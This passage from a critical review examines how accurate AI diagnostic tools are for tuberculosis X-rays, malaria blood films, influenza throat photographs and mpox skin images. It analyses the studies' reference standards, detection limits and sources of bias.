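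CAD4TB and qXR each scored 10 of the 18 people who received treatment below the usual cut-offs, and Lunit scored 8 below. Six of the 10 and four of the 8 had suspicious lesions on PET–CT. One person had tuberculosis in an induced sputum sample and a lesion on PET–CT, but a doctor read the X-ray as normal and all three products scored it below the cut-off. The software therefore failed to predict some tuberculosis cases because it did not detect existing lesions. A lower cut-off would catch some of them.

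### Other studies of people without symptoms

Larger studies also find that the software is less accurate in people without symptoms. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) pooled five community studies in South Africa, with 501 people who had tuberculosis and 938 who did not. The AUC of CAD4TB was 0.79 in people without symptoms and 0.85 in people with them. To catch 90% of all cases, the researchers had to lower the cut-off to 5 on a scale of 0 to 100, which gave a specificity of only 45%.

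Scott and colleagues also report that the software detected almost everyone who was probably infectious. They counted people as probably infectious if they had bacteria visible in their sputum under a microscope, live bacteria in their cough, or cavities that an expert saw on their X-ray. Including cavities favours the software, because they are among the easier signs for it to detect.

An X-ray may also show too little for anyone to detect. Mendelsohn and colleagues collected sputum from nearly all of 979 adult household contacts in South Africa and found 51 with tuberculosis, 42 of whom had no symptoms. Human readers judged the X-ray abnormal for 23 (56%) of the 41 patients without symptoms who were X-rayed and for 8 of the 9 with symptoms. WHO's guidelines cite a sensitivity of 95% for chest X-rays. Verification bias inflates that figure, which comes mainly from surveys that took sputum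 only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. Ten studies that tested everyone had a pooled sensitivity of 62%.

Software can detect some cases that human readers miss. Wang, Wei and colleagues report that in the rural South African survey Keter's team reanalysed, a radiologist read the lungs as normal in 19 of 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis, 15 of whom had no symptoms. But the software could find these people only with a cut-off so low that 60% of participants would have needed a sputum test.

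The same review describes a favourable study from India, in which doctors diagnosed tuberculosis in 20 of 51 people without symptoms whom the software had flagged. This positive predictive value of 39% is high for screening, but it does not measure how many cases the software missed, and the doctors could diagnose tuberculosis without a positive laboratory test.

### A favourable result from China

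The most encouraging evidence on prediction comes from rural Jiangshan, in eastern China. In *The performance of computer-aided detection for chest radiography in tuberculosis screening*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used version 2 of the JF CXR-1 software to score X-rays taken in 2020 of 49,919 people aged 65 and over. Most of them had further X-rays in 2021 and 2022. A national registry recorded 101 confirmed cases among them over the three years. The software flagged 84 of these people in the year of their diagnosis, while radiologists flagged 46. The software also flagged ten times as many X-rays overall, about 12% against 1%.

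In 2020 the software flagged 6,086 people who were not diagnosed with tuberculosis that year. Over the next two years, 45 of them (0.74%) were diagnosed, compared with 29 of the roughly 43,800 people with lower scores (0.07%). The rate of recorded tuberculosis was about 11 times as high in the flagged group. Among the flagged people, risk also rose with the score, from 0.2% in the lowest quarter to 1.9% in the highest.

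This association is much stronger than the one in Khayelitsha, but the study could not show whether each of the 45 people developed tuberculosis after the X-ray or already had it and was diagnosed late. Clinics tested people for tuberculosis when the radiologists found their X-rays suspicious. In 2020 the radiologists agreed with the software on only 353 of the 6,108 people it flagged, so most of the others probably had no sputum test that year. In Khayelitsha, thorough sputum testing removed people who already had tuberculosis from the group at the start, and the remaining association was weak. The studies also differed in participants' ages, software and length of follow-up, so thorough testing may not explain the whole difference.

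The distinction between predicting disease and detecting it may matter less to patients. They benefit if the software finds a case that would otherwise go unnoticed for a year.

### Wrong or early

When the software gives a high score but the sputum test is negative, the software may have mistaken an old scar for tuberculosis, the sputum test may have missed the bacteria, or the disease may be too early to release any. CT scans of people with negative COVID-19 swabs were ambiguous in the same way, but with tuberculosis the ambiguity can last for years.

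The software's apparent accuracy therefore depends on the reference standard. In Khayelitsha, qXR flagged 39 people. One routine sputum test confirmed tuberculosis in 5 of them (13%). All the tests done at the start confirmed it in 13 (33%), and counting later diagnoses raises the total to 17 (44%). The remaining 22 had all had tuberculosis before, so old scars probably explain most of their high scores.

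Following people for years helps show whether a high score was right, but not in every case. Someone who falls ill two years later may have caught the infection after the X-ray, in which case the high score was a coincidence. Someone who never falls ill may have had an active lesion that healed.

*Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey* (Ruperez, Busang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 254 people in Zambia and South Africa who had a CAD4TB score of at least 70 but no laboratory evidence of tuberculosis. The researchers re-examined 162 of them after a median of nine months, and 10 had developed the disease, a rate of 7% a year (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 13.3). A pooled analysis of studies from before drug treatment existed found a similar rate of 10% a year. But 65% of those re-examined had had tuberculosis before, so many of the high scores may have reflected damage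 from that earlier disease.

X-rays can also help to interpret an unclear sputum test. Xpert Ultra, a newer version of Xpert, reports a "trace" result when it detects very little bacterial DNA. A Ugandan study, *Long-term risk of tuberculosis among individuals with Xpert Ultra trace screening results*, followed people with trace results whom doctors had not initially diagnosed with tuberculosis. Their estimated risk of being diagnosed within two years was about 28%, compared with 3% for people with negative tests. Among people with trace results, those whose first X-ray looked abnormal to radiologists were diagnosed at 14.6 times the rate of the others, though the confidence interval ran from 3.3 to 63.8.

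A programme could repeat the sputum test in people with high scores. Wang, Wei and colleagues report that a mobile programme in Nigeria found 11 more cases by following up people who had scored at least 80 on CAD4TB but had one negative Xpert test. Treating everyone with a high score would be harder to justify. In Khayelitsha, it would have meant giving months of drugs to the 34 people whom qXR flagged but whose routine test was negative, and only 12 of them had tuberculosis or developed it later. Milder preventive treatment might not be enough for those 12. Esmail and colleagues cite an analysis of people with abnormal X-rays and negative sputum, in which combinations of three or four drugs worked better than treatment based on isoniazid, a standard preventive drug. Follow-up avoids unnecessary treatment, but it works only if staff can find people again. Ruperez and colleagues could not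 re-examine 92 of their 254 participants.

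## Malaria parasites in blood films: from cropped cells to field clinics

There were an estimated 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024, according to WHO figures cited in *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites* (Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe and colleagues, 2026). A chest X-ray shows the damage tuberculosis does to the lungs, but a stained blood film shows malaria parasites themselves, so a microscopist can check a network's findings by looking at the objects it flagged. Light infections are hard to detect because there may be only one parasite for every 50,000 red blood cells.

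### Thick films, thin films and the count

Microscopists usually prepare two films from a patient's blood and colour them with Giemsa, a dye that darkens the parasites' nuclei. In the thin film the red cells lie in a single layer, so the microscopist can see each parasite inside its cell and identify the species. The species matters because *Plasmodium falciparum* kills far more often than the others and the treatments differ. The thick film is better for finding parasites when there are few of them, because it puts more blood into each view. Staining bursts its red cells, leaving the parasites among the white cells. The youngest parasites, called rings, have a round nucleus and a crescent of paler material, and specks of dye can look much like them.

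To estimate how heavy the infection is, the microscopist counts parasites alongside white cells and assumes 8,000 white cells in each microlitre (µL, a millionth of a litre) of blood. A count of 10 parasites and 500 white cells would give 10 ÷ 500 × 8,000, or 160 parasites per µL.

WHO guidelines require readers to count against 500 white cells, which correspond to only a sixteenth of a microlitre of blood. At 50 parasites per µL, that much blood contains about three parasites on average, and about 4% of samples contain none. *Driving down Poisson error can offset classification error in clinical tasks* (2024) therefore puts the detection limit at about 50 parasites per µL even for a perfect reader. Examining more blood lowers the limit, and a machine can do this without getting tired.

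The EasyScan GO is a scanning microscope made by Motic that uses software from Global Health Labs, a research organisation. *Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO* (Das, Vongpromek and colleagues, 2022) describes how it reads a thick film. The microscope photographs 144 areas at several depths, because parasites lie at different levels in the film. Fast, simple programs pick out candidate objects and discard most of them, and a CNN classifies the rest as parasites or artefacts. The software divides the number of suspected parasites by the number of white cells and reports malaria if the result exceeds a preset threshold. It infers the species mainly from the balance of young and mature parasites, since mature *P. falciparum* parasites rarely circulate in the blood.

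### 27,558 cropped cells

Most published malaria networks do only the classification step. Many use the public collection of cell images on which Hou and colleagues compared ways of splitting the data. Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues (2018), in *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection*, describe how researchers at the US National Institutes of Health assembled it. Staff at a hospital in Chittagong, Bangladesh, used a smartphone attached to a microscope to photograph thin films from 150 people with *P. falciparum* and 50 healthy people. An expert in Bangkok marked the infected cells, and a program located and outlined the individual red cells. The collection contains 27,558 images of single cells, exactly half of them infected.

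Rajaraman and colleagues used transfer learning, training only a new final classifier on the cell images. Their best network classified 98.6% of cells correctly with a random split and 95.9% with a split by patient. They attributed the drop to differences in staining between patients. They called the second figure "patient level", but it is still the share of cells, not patients, classified correctly.

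They also calculated that the network needed to test 11 cells to return 10 positive results. This figure applies only if all 11 cells are infected, and in a light infection almost every cell is healthy.

Later studies reported even higher accuracy on the same collection, with results up to 99.96% in *An optimised YOLOv4 deep learning model for efficient malarial cell detection*. Studies often leave diagnosing patients to future work. For example, *A hybrid machine learning approach for automated malaria diagnosis* describes a network tested on single cells, with plans to combine its predictions for each patient later.

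### Why 95% of cells is not 95% of patients

Suppose a network wrongly flags 1% of healthy cells and examines 5,000 cells from each person. It will report about 50 false parasites in everyone, including people without malaria. The number of real parasites depends on the infection:

| Parasites per µL | Real parasites among 5,000 cells | False parasites |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | about 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 |
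| 100 | 0.1 | 50 |

In the last row, about nine samples in ten contain no parasites. Examining 250,000 cells would yield about five real parasites and 2,500 false positives.

The software could subtract the 2,500 if every patient had the same number of false alarms. But staining and debris vary. A patient whose false-alarm rate was 1.2% would have 500 more false parasites than one whose rate was 1%, a difference 100 times the number of real ones. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2022), in *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis*, all from Global Health Labs, express this as a formula for the lightest infection that a system can reliably detect:

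detection limit = 3.3 × (standard deviation of false alarms per µL between patients) ÷ (share of real parasites detected)

The factor of 3.3 allows for a healthy patient with unusually many false alarms and an infected patient with unusually few. If the false alarms have a standard deviation of 60 per µL and the network detects 80% of the parasites, the detection limit is about 250 parasites per µL. Lowering it to 100 per µL, which Delahunt and colleagues consider roughly the clinical requirement, would mean reducing the standard deviation to 24 per µL, or about one false alarm per 200,000 red cells.

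Pooling cells from different patients also hides missed infections. Delahunt and colleagues give the example of one patient with 50,000 parasites per µL and three with 300 each. A network that detected every parasite in the first patient and none in the others would detect 98% of the parasites but only one of the four infected patients.

Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EMFE*, measured the problem on the Chittagong cells. Their classifier measures five properties of each cell instead of using a CNN. It classified 94.6% of cells correctly, compared with about 97% for three CNNs they trained on the same patient-based splits. They then counted how many cells it flagged for each patient:

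| Flagged cells needed to call a patient infected | Infected patients detected (of 150) | Healthy people wrongly flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 43 |
| 3 | 148 | 18 |
| 10 | 131 | 0 |
| 20 | 95 | 0 |

The rule in the first row would still have failed with a CNN. The healthy people had an average of 68 cells each, so at the 97.2% specificity of Rajaraman's best network, about six in seven of them would still have had at least one cell wrongly classified as infected.

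Al Kafi and colleagues tried the cut-offs on the same patients they report, and the infections were easy to detect, so their results may overstate how well the rule requiring ten cells works. Even in the quarter of patients with the smallest share of infected cells, an average of 8.6% of their cells in the collection were infected. At 100 parasites per µL, the share would be 0.002%.

### The EasyScan GO in the field

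Das and colleagues tested the EasyScan GO on 2,250 blood films from 11 countries in Africa, Asia and South America in 2018 and 2019. The patients had a fever or had recently had one, and the study excluded people with severe malaria. Two microscopists read each film, with a third reading if they disagreed. None of the films came from sites that had supplied training images.

This is one of several trials of the same family of devices, which *Evaluation of an automated microscope using machine learning* (2023) summarises alongside its own results from travellers returning to London:

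| Trial | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, with an earlier microscope | PCR | 72% | 85% |
| Thailand and Indonesia | Expert microscopy | 89% | 97% |
| 11 countries | Expert microscopy | 91% | 76% |
| London | Expert microscopy | 88% | 89% |

The London study's 85% specificity for the 11 countries covers only the sites with better-prepared films. At the other sites specificity was 52%, so the device flagged almost half of the people without malaria. Dirty or badly stained films contained more artefacts than the software allowed for, but expert microscopists could still read them, so the software was at least partly at fault.

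In London, the device flagged 221 of 1,202 people, but microscopists found parasites in only 99 of the 221. The device's report includes pictures of the suspected parasites, so a trained person can quickly reject many false alarms. The study was not fully independent, because the software's developers helped analyse the data and the fund that had backed the device paid for the study.

Sensitivity in the 11 countries fell sharply in light infections:

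| Parasites per µL | Films | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 102 | 57% |
| 200–2,000 | 181 | 90% |
| 2,000–16,000 | 330 | 98% |
| 16,000–200,000 | 327 | 95% |
| Over 200,000 | 29 | 100% |

Even the 57% may overstate how well the device detects the lightest infections. It flagged 24% of films in which microscopists saw no parasites, so it would probably have flagged a similar share of the lightest infections because of artefacts alone. Das and colleagues acknowledge that artefacts can raise sensitivity in this way. Sensitivity was higher at the sites with poorer films (94%) than at the others (89%).

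The software can also miss a heavy infection. In London, it missed a sample with about 35,000 parasites per µL, possibly because treatment had changed the parasites' appearance.

The device was better at identifying species. Of the infections it detected in the 11 countries, it correctly identified 93% of *P. falciparum* and 92% of *P. vivax* if a report of both species counts as correct, and 86% and 82% if it doesn't. In London it recognised 86 of 87 *P. falciparum* infections but gave the label *P. vivax* to every other species it recognised, although five of the 12 non-falciparum infections were *P. ovale* and one was *P. malariae*. Its training images included few examples of those two species.

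Its density counts were poor. In the 11 countries, only 23% were within 25% of the microscopists' count, and some differed by a factor of ten. Two readings of the same film on the same device could differ threefold. In London, part of the error came from assuming 8,000 white cells per µL, when the patients averaged 5,430. Using each patient's own white cell count raised the share of accurate counts to 50%. Such errors matter most when researchers repeatedly count parasites after treatment to look for drug resistance.

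Das and colleagues rated the device at WHO competence level 2 for detecting parasites and identifying species, where level 1 is expert, but at level 4 for false alarms and density counts. *Performance of a fully‐automated system on a WHO malaria microscopy evaluation slide* reported that the device had done better on a set of WHO examination slides. It correctly determined whether malaria was present on 33 of 35 slides and counted parasites accurately on 10 of 20, which earned it level 1 for both tasks. However, the set had no infections below 80 parasites per µL, which are the hardest to find.

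### Newer devices in Ghana and Spain

The miLab, from the South Korean company Noul, avoids much of the variation between films by preparing and staining its own. A worker puts 5 µL of blood into a cartridge, and the machine makes a thin film, scans about 200,000 red cells and reports a result within 15 to 25 minutes. Two recent studies compared it with PCR, which detects parasite DNA and can find infections too light for a microscope:

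| Study and reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, miLab | 94% | 99% |
| Ghana, microscopists, with an expert settling disagreements | 86% | 98% |
| Ghana, first routine microscopist | 88% | 100% |
| Ghana, second routine microscopist | 60% | 97% |
| Spain, miLab | 63% | 95% |
| Spain, expert microscopist using thin films | 62% | 100% |

Addae and colleagues ran the Ghanaian study on 300 patients with fever at three health facilities around Kumasi in 2024 and 2025. Clinics would use the device on patients like these, and it did at least as well as the microscopists. The gap between the two routine microscopists also shows how much a patient's diagnosis can depend on who is on duty.

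In *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings*, Martín-Ramírez, Lanza-Suárez and colleagues (2026) tested 400 samples that Spanish hospitals had sent to the national malaria laboratory. They attribute the low sensitivity of both the miLab and the microscopist to infections that only PCR could detect. The Spanish figure is therefore probably a better guide than the Ghanaian one to how the device would perform when many infections are very light.

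Martín-Ramírez and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the miLab works without expert microscopists. The device returned "review needed" for 63 samples, which an expert then had to classify, and gave no valid result for another 50, together 28% of the samples. It also reported six *P. falciparum* infections as *P. vivax*. In Sudan, *Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites* compared fully automatic results with results an operator had corrected. According to Addae and colleagues, the correction raised agreement with expert microscopy from 0.65 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

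Addae and colleagues also report that the miLab could detect infections as light as 9 parasites per µL, compared with 64 for the microscopists. These are the lowest densities each method recorded, not densities at which it reliably detects malaria. The figure of 9 is hard to reconcile with the number of cells scanned. One parasite among 200,000 red cells corresponds to 25 per µL, and at that density about 37% of scans would contain no parasite.

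The miLab also undercounts parasites. Its estimates in Ghana were on average about a quarter of the microscopists'. If this also applies to light infections, a reading of 9 may come from a person with considerably more parasites. One of the six infections it missed had 12,760 parasites per µL by the microscopists' estimate, so low density was not the only reason for its errors.

### Rapid tests, PCR and films without parasites

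Many clinics diagnose malaria with rapid tests, which detect parasite proteins in a drop of blood and need no microscope. Neither the Ghanaian nor the Spanish study compared the miLab with rapid tests, so it is unclear which would find more infections. Rapid tests are easier to use, but they don't count parasites and can miss those that lack the genes for the proteins the tests detect.

*Performance of rapid diagnostic tests, microscopy, and qPCR* compared the three methods in 4,454 villagers in Tanzania, with or without symptoms. Rapid tests were positive for 44.4%, microscopy for 32.1% and PCR for 39.8%. At least 200 people therefore tested positive on a rapid test but negative by PCR, perhaps because parasite proteins can remain in the blood after treatment. Microscopy missed at least 340 people who tested positive by PCR. A device that only matched the microscopists would miss many of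 the same infections.

The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic* reports that AI was more accurate than PCR. The field results give little reason to believe this for light infections, since in Spain the miLab missed more than a third of the infections that PCR detected.

When a blood film has too few parasites to find, a network might look for changes in the red cells instead. *Detection of malaria infection from parasite-free blood smears* reports a proof of concept from Benin, in which a network used subtle changes in the cells, such as in their pale centres and the shape of their membranes, to detect infections too light for microscopy. This is the strongest claim of early detection for malaria, because the network does not need a parasite in the film. But iron deficiency also changes the pale centres of red cells, and it is common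 in many places with malaria. A convincing test would need PCR results for everyone and a comparison group that included uninfected people with anaemia, with all the films prepared in the same way.

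## Diagnosis from ordinary photographs: influenza in the throat and mpox on the skin

A photograph needs no blood sample, X-ray machine or microscope, so a network that could diagnose an infection from one might work in any clinic or on a patient's phone. Developers have tried this for influenza, using pictures of the back of the throat, and for mpox, using pictures of the skin. Both kinds of photograph show the body's reaction rather than the virus itself, and other infections can cause similar reactions.

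### A camera for the back of the throat

The Tokyo company Aillis makes nodoca, a camera that a doctor or nurse puts into the patient's mouth. A clear cover holds down the tongue while the camera takes a rapid series of pictures, mainly of follicles, small round swellings of lymph tissue on the back wall of the throat. The *Review Report* (2022) on nodoca by Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) notes that two Japanese doctors had reported that follicles of a characteristic shape identified influenza with 98.8% sensitivity and 100% specificity, sometimes within an hour of the fever starting.

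Japanese clinics usually diagnose influenza with an antigen test, which detects viral protein on a swab pushed deep into the nose. The protein takes time to build up, so the test misses many infections on the first day. Earlier research cited in the review found overall sensitivities of 52% to 62%. A camera that worked in the first hours could catch infections that the antigen test misses. Photographing the throat also hurts less, with an average pain score of 0.8 against 5.1 for the swab.

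Besides the photographs, nodoca uses a 26-item questionnaire that staff fill in, covering age, temperature, pulse, cough, contact with infected people and the time of the first symptom. One CNN, pretrained on ImageNet, scores up to five of the clearest pictures. A second CNN uses both the pictures and the questionnaire answers, and other programs combine the first CNN's score with those answers. A final formula combines all the results into one probability of influenza.

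In *Examining the Use of an Artificial Intelligence Model to Diagnose Influenza* (2022), Okiyama, Fukuda and colleagues trained the company's system on 25,168 images from 7,831 patients with influenza-like symptoms at 64 hospitals and clinics between November 2019 and January 2020. They then tested it on 659 patients recruited at 11 sites up to mid-March 2020. Every patient had a PCR test, which served as the reference standard.

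The system flagged 149 of the 196 patients with influenza and 55 of the 463 without it, which is a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 88%. The AUC was 0.90. About 30% of these patients had influenza, so 73% of those it flagged were infected, as were 10% of those it did not flag.

The design avoids the worst faults of the COVID-19 studies, because people with and without influenza came to the same clinics in the same weeks with the same complaints. However, the test was not fully independent. According to the PMDA review, Aillis first ran the trial with an earlier version of the software, which missed its sensitivity target. The company then changed the program and ran the new version on the same patients' stored data.

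PMDA accepted the company's assurance that it had not tuned the new version to these patients, partly because the version did about as well on patients from the earlier research study. The new version narrowly met its targets, with lower confidence limits of 70.7% for sensitivity and 85.5% for specificity against required minimums of 70% and 85%. Testing it on a second group of patients would have been more convincing.

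### How much the photograph adds

Okiyama and colleagues compared three versions of the system on the training patients, using cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on most of the patients and test on the rest. Aillis later added a COVID-19 reading to the same camera, and Okiyama, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *A 3-Tier AI Model for COVID-19 Triage Using Pharyngeal Images*, made the same comparison for that disease. The AUCs were:

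| Information used | Influenza | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs alone | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Clinical information alone | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.78 |

For both diseases, the questionnaire and examination were more useful for diagnosis than the photograph. Adding the photograph to the influenza system raised its AUC by 0.04, a real gain but much smaller than the reports on follicles would suggest. If the follicles were nearly always present in influenza and absent in other illnesses, the photographs alone would give an AUC close to 1.0.

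Nobody has published the same comparison for the 659 trial patients. To prevent tampering, an outside company calculated the trial results, and the developers could not run further analyses on the data.

The network seems to respond to the right part of the throat. Two doctors on the team examined saliency maps for 200 patients and found that the network highlighted the follicles in 73% of those with influenza and 38% of those without. The 38% figure suggests that follicles are not specific to influenza.

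On the same 200 patients, the system had an AUC of 0.89, while three doctors who reviewed the stored pictures and clinical information scored between 0.73 and 0.76. But the patients came from the training stage, so the system may already have learned from them. The doctors were members of the development team, and doctors do not ordinarily diagnose influenza from photographs.

### The first hours of illness

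The PMDA review does report sensitivity by time since the first symptom. Its six-hour bands are very small, so the table below combines them into twelve-hour bands. It includes only patients with a positive PCR test:

| Hours since first symptom | Flagged by nodoca | Positive on the antigen test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | 14 of 17 (82%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| 12–24 | 63 of 87 (72%) | 61 of 88 (69%) |
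| 24–36 | 43 of 53 (81%) | 49 of 54 (91%) |
| 36–48 | 28 of 36 (78%) | 34 of 37 (92%) |
| 48 or more | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The pattern fits the theory that follicles appear early and fade while viral protein builds up. But nodoca's apparent advantage in the first 12 hours is a difference of only three patients out of 17. With so few patients, its true sensitivity could be from about 57% to 96%, and the antigen test's from 38% to 86%. In the first six hours, each method detected three of five infections. None of the differences between the methods was statistically significant. The review also doesn't report specificity for each period, so it is unclear whether nodoca gives more false positives in people who have just fallen ill.

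Over all periods, the antigen test detected 79% of the infections, compared with 52% to 62% in the earlier research and 76% for nodoca. PMDA concluded that Aillis had not shown nodoca to be as sensitive as the antigen test. Aillis had asked for approval as a substitute for that test, but PMDA approved nodoca only as an aid to diagnosis and required a warning that its sensitivity may change with time since onset. The company still advertises early use, and AMED's *SaMDを用いた感染症検査の時短化とタスクシフティングの経済効果測定研究* (2026), a summary of an Aillis project funded by Japan's medical research agency, lists "usable from early after onset" among the product's advantages.

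### The camera after the pandemic

The trial ended before COVID-19 was common in Japan. Mori, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease diagnosis by artificial intelligence (AI)*, tested nodoca in 813 patients, half of them under 15, at a Japanese hospital and a clinic between February 2024 and March 2025. They compared nodoca with the antigen test and had no PCR results for most patients, so their figures measure agreement with the antigen test, not accuracy.

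Among patients without COVID-19, nodoca flagged 125 of the 269 who had a positive influenza antigen test (47%). In the approval trial, it flagged 121 of 154 such patients (79%). Positive antigen results are rarely wrong, so most of the 144 patients it did not flag probably had influenza.

The cause of the drop is unclear. The product's current label, *nodoca（ノドカ）* (2025), warns that the influenza network was trained on images taken no later than January 2020, and the virus and the patients may both have changed since then. Influenza B was more common than in the trial, but nodoca flagged similar shares of A and B infections. Nodoca and the antigen test agreed in 62% of cases in Mori and colleagues' study, compared with 75% in an earlier comparison by Kawano, Oyamada and colleagues (2023), *A Practical Influenza Diagnosis Using Artificial Intelligence-equipped Medical Devices*.

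nodoca also flagged 127 patients whose antigen test was negative. They had fallen ill a median of 18 hours before the test, compared with 27 hours for patients whom only the antigen test identified. Mori and colleagues take this as a sign that nodoca can detect influenza earlier. Some of the 127 probably did have early influenza. But if the antigen test had caught 79% of infections, as in the approval trial, it would have missed only about 72, and at least 55 of the 127 would have been false alarms.

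The timing is also weak evidence, because the system receives the time of the first symptom as an input. In the training data, patients with influenza came to the clinic sooner than the others, so the system could have learned to give recent illnesses a higher score whatever the throat looked like. It could also have relied on cough, fever and contact with infected people, which were all more common among the patients whom only nodoca flagged.

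nodoca's clearest errors involved COVID-19. Of 99 patients with COVID-19 and a negative influenza antigen test, it flagged 23 as having influenza, and PCR confirmed that none of the 23 had it. Like influenza, COVID-19 can produce follicles in the throat. PMDA had noted in 2022 that the company had too little evidence to show that nodoca could distinguish influenza from other infections with the same sign.

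The COVID-19 reading that Aillis added does not solve the problem. In a test on 696 patients, the software gave no decision for 507 (73%). The 80% sensitivity on the label excludes those patients. The software flagged 61 of all 247 patients with COVID-19 (25%), and 15 of the 103 patients it cleared were infected.

### Mpox pictures gathered from the web

Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox that causes blisters and sores. In 2022 it spread to dozens of countries where it had been rare, mostly among men who have sex with men. Laboratories confirm it by PCR on material from a sore. Because the sores are visible, many teams quickly trained networks to recognise them in photographs. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Monkeypox*, a 2023 review, describes a shortage of public images for training.

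Researchers filled the gap by collecting pictures from websites, news reports and journals. *MpoxNet* notes that one of the resulting datasets, the Mpox Skin Image Dataset, is frequently reused. Of its 770 images, 279 show mpox and the others show chickenpox, measles or healthy skin.

Reported accuracies on small collections of this kind are high. Jaradat, Al Mamlook and colleagues (2023) reported about 98% in *Automated Monkeypox Skin Lesion Detection Using Deep Learning and Transfer Learning Techniques*, and Eliwa, El Koshiry and colleagues (2023) reported about 95% in *Utilizing convolutional neural networks to classify monkeypox skin lesions*. Zhao, Lyu and Zhang (2025) also adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet in *Can deep learning technology really recognize Mpox?*, and concluded that deep learning can recognize the disease.

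Such figures are little guide to how well a network would work in a clinic. In the 770-image collection, 293 pictures show healthy skin, which is easy to tell from a rash. A network that recognised all of these but only 85% of the diseased skin would still be 91% accurate. If developers held back a fifth of the images for testing, about 56 of the test images would show mpox, so each missed case would lower the sensitivity by almost two percentage points. The comparison diseases also leave out syphilis and other conditions that an adult in a sexual health clinic might have.

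The pictures may also be unrepresentative, because people tend to publish striking cases. As with the merged COVID-19 collections, images of different diseases often come from different places, so a network may learn to recognize the source of an image instead of the disease. Jaradat and colleagues list "early diagnosis" among their keywords, but testing that claim requires knowing when each rash began, which published pictures often don't include.

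### A larger test

Thieme, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A deep-learning algorithm to classify skin lesions from mpox virus infection*, also had few mpox images but had a far better comparison group. They collected 676 images of mpox and 138,522 of other skin conditions from eight dermatology collections. They trained a CNN on 518 of the mpox images and 12,045 of the others, and tested it on the rest.

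The training and test images also came from different sources. The mpox images for training came from journals, news reports and social media. The 158 mpox images for testing came from patients with laboratory-confirmed infections, either in published case reports or at Stanford University's hospital. The non-mpox images came from one collection for training and seven different collections for testing.

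In cross-validation on the training images, sensitivity was 83% and specificity 96.5%. On the test images, sensitivity was 91% and specificity 89.8%. The AUC was 0.97 both times, which suggests that the network ranked the new images equally well but gave them higher scores overall. The share of images of other conditions that it wrongly flagged ranged from 3.4% to 22% across collections. If the network had only learned to recognise the collection that supplied its training images, it would have flagged far more of the images from the other seven.

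The prospective part of the study is much smaller than the totals suggest. It includes 63 pictures of 12 men with confirmed mpox at Stanford in July and August 2022. The network detected mpox in 89% of the pictures. Like the CT test on 15 COVID-19 patients, this test included very few people and did not measure specificity.

### Look-alikes, skin tone and body site

The overall specificity hides large differences between conditions:

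| Condition | Pictures wrongly flagged as mpox |
|---|---|
| Orf, a virus caught from sheep and goats | 42.9% |
| Chickenpox | 34.6% |
| Molluscum contagiosum, a viral skin infection | 27.3% |
| Cherry angioma, a harmless red spot common in older people | 26.7% |
| Eczema | 16.5% |
| Acne | 16.0% |
| Allergic contact dermatitis | 6.5% |

Human experts also struggle to tell orf from mpox. The comparison set included syphilis, measles, scabies, impetigo and allergic reactions to drugs as well. Chickenpox matters most, because it is common and often leads doctors to suspect mpox. A specificity of 90% across all skin conditions therefore overstates how well the network would do on the patients doctors find hardest to diagnose.

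Thieme and colleagues classified skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark). The network detected 86% to 100% of the mpox pictures in each group. The test set had only one mpox picture of type VI skin, so the network's sensitivity for the darkest skin is unknown, although Thieme and colleagues describe its performance as robust across skin tones.

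There were enough pictures of other conditions to measure the false-alarm rate, which rose with darker skin, from 7.4% for type I to 12.1% for type V and 13.9% for type VI. Thieme and colleagues suggest that the inflammation around a sore is harder to detect on dark skin. Another possible explanation is the mix of skin types in the training pictures. Mpox has long been endemic in parts of Africa, and 97 of the 518 mpox training pictures (19%) showed type VI skin. If dark skin was rarer in the other training pictures, the network could have learned to treat it as weak evidence of mpox.

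The network's accuracy also varied by body site. It detected every mpox picture of the genital and anal area, but only 79% of those of the head and 81% of those of the arms and hands. Among pictures of other conditions, it wrongly identified mpox in 3.6% of those of the genital and anal area, 8.8% of those of the torso and 19.1% of those showing several parts of the body. Close-up pictures therefore seem to work best.

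Thieme and colleagues also claim that the network can detect mpox early, because it recognised 96% of pictures of sores less than seven days old and 85% of older ones. This is useful, but it applies to people who already have visible sores, which a doctor could swab. The network recognised one of three pictures of an mpox rash without a distinct sore.

### The newer strain, children and African clinics

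The mpox virus has two main branches, called clades. Clade 2 caused the 2022 outbreak, and the test images also showed clade 2. Of the 676 mpox pictures, 56 showed children and only 38, all from publications, were known to show clade 1. None of the test pictures was known to show a woman with mpox.

Since then a newer strain, clade 1b, has spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It affects younger people and more women and girls than the 2022 outbreak did, and patients tend to have more sores. There appears to be no published test of a photograph classifier on clade 1b, or on patients in African clinics. For children, Thieme and colleagues could report only that the network wrongly flagged 6.8% of pictures of other conditions, compared with 4% in adults.

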